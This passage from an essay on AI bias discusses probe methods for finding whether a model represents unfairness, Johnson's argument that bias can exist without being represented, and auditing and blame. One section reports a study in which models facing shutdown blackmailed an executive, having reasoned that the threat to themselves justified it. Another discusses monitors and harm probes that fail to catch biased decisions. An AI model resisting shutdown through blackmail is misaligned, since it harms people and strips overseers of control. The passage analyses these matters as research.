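5. Compute the score s = h · v, where h is the activity just before the decision, and compare

D = mean s when the replacement changes the decision − mean s when it doesn't

6. Strengthen and weaken v as the model decides, and see whether the bias changes.

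Every résumé in the comparison mentions the deaf club and ends in rejection, so neither the word "deaf" nor the rejection can explain a difference. The cases where the decision changes will tend to be closer calls, so the researchers should compare only decisions where the model was equally uncertain. A positive D would suggest that the model represents the unfairness of its decision. If altering v also changed the bias more than altering a random direction did, the representation would be able to influence the decision.

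The controls matter because probes make mistakes in both directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Maruyama and Pace's probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well even in a nearly untrained model, which can't have learned what the prompts meant. The probes did much worse on reworded prompts, so they were apparently detecting differences in vocabulary.

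Probes can also miss information that a model represents. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who uses a probe to look for gender information. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. On a realistic set of sentences, most of which mention no demographic attribute, the probe scores 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer clues, the same probe on the same model scores 0.55, which the auditor can't distinguish from guessing.

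### Bias with nothing behind it to find

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a system can be biased without representing the bias. Johnson's example is a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It stores people's ages, each labeled "good" or "bad". For a new person, it finds the five stored people closest in age and predicts the label that most of them have.

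Suppose the new person is 70 and the five closest people are 66, 68, 71, 73 and 75, four of them labeled "bad". The program predicts that the new person is bad with computers too. If the other stored examples follow the same pattern, it will predict this for most older people, so it acts as though it believed that old people are bad with computers. But its code contains only ages, labels and a rule for measuring distance. The same code could distinguish skis from snowboards by their length and width. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit" because the stereotype emerges from the arrangement of the examples and isn't stored anywhere as a rule.

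Johnson suggests that people might have biases of this kind. A colleague who rushes to help an elderly professor join a video call may be acting from a habit of treating new people like similar people from the past, without any hidden belief about old people. In *The Structure of Bias*, Johnson argues more generally against theories that look for bias only in a person's representations and ignore how the mind uses them.

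Removing the sensitive fact may not help, a difficulty Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. If a programmer deletes everyone's age, the program could use trust in Fox News instead, since that channel's viewers tend to be old, and still mark down many older people. Deleting the proxy as well may make the program less accurate, because unjust social conditions can make such facts useful for prediction. Johnson concludes that no purely technical fix will solve the problem.

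A language model is more complicated than this program, and it does represent race and many stereotypes. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring gaps by editing a model's representations of race and gender, so those gaps depended at least partly on the model representing the group. But Johnson's argument still applies to whether a model represents the stereotype or the harm. A model could represent that an applicant is deaf, and lower the applicant's rating through thousands of small associations, without representing either "deaf people make poor bookkeepers" or "this is unfair". In *Aligned but Blind*, the model may not even have represented race, because it treated "black" as a colour.

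Johnson shows that such a bias is possible but doesn't establish that any particular chatbot has one. To establish that a chatbot does, researchers would have to find a biased decision in which well-tested probes detect no stereotype and no unfairness. Even then, the model might represent one of these in a form the probes couldn't read.

### When a model states that it is doing wrong

Some models have written that an action was harmful and then taken it anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Some first wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then argued that the threat to them or to their goal justified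 it.

Those models wrote about the harm while deciding and still went ahead with the blackmail. That is much closer to knowing wrongdoing than anything in the hiring studies. The written admission doesn't prove that the models internally represented the action as harmful, and the persona view can still explain the blackmail, because the scenario reads like a thriller. But an overseer who read the reasoning would have had a warning.

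Blackmail is also easy to recognise because the threat is written in the email. Recognising that a single hiring decision is unfair requires comparing it with the decision the model would have made about a similar candidate from another group. A model can therefore be good at recognising blackmail but bad at recognising its own discrimination, and training it to take ethics more seriously might improve only its recognition of blackmail.

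### Consequences for detection and blame

If a model can make a biased decision without recognising it as harmful, methods that look for bad intent will miss some biased decisions. A monitor that reads the bookkeeper's rejection would find a sensible remark about large accounts. A harm probe might detect nothing. A detector for the villainous characters behind emergent misalignment might also miss the bias, since a model can mark down a deaf applicant while playing a courteous professional.

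Outcome tests don't depend on what the model represents. Counterfactual pairs revealed Gemma's secret biases as well as biases nobody had planted, and they would also reveal the age bias in Johnson's program. But these pairs can miss proxies. If a model marks down certain postcodes, changing the applicant's name while keeping the address won't reveal the bias. So an auditor also has to compare results for whole groups and ask whether each fact that produces a gap is relevant to the job.

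A fair result also applies only to the system the auditor tested. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model repeatedly rewrite the mortgage prompt, and some versions made the decisions significantly biased against Black-named applicants without any explicit instruction to discriminate. Retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters of the model making the decisions had a similar effect. A bank should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

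Blame can also rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care over a risk one should have foreseen, which the usual contrast between an innocent machine and a malicious one leaves out. A landlord who never checks the gas boiler is at fault if the tenants are poisoned, even if he didn't mean to harm them. A company that lets a chatbot reject applicants without testing it is in a similar position, because published audits have made the risk foreseeable and testing with counterfactual pairs costs little.

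Negligence fits the company better than the model. The model is negligent only if it could have taken more care and owed the applicant that care, and both claims are disputed. The company's responsibility doesn't depend on either claim. If its tests show that the system disadvantages deaf applicants and it keeps using the system unchanged, "negligent" is too mild, because the company knows about the harm even if the model has no representation of it.
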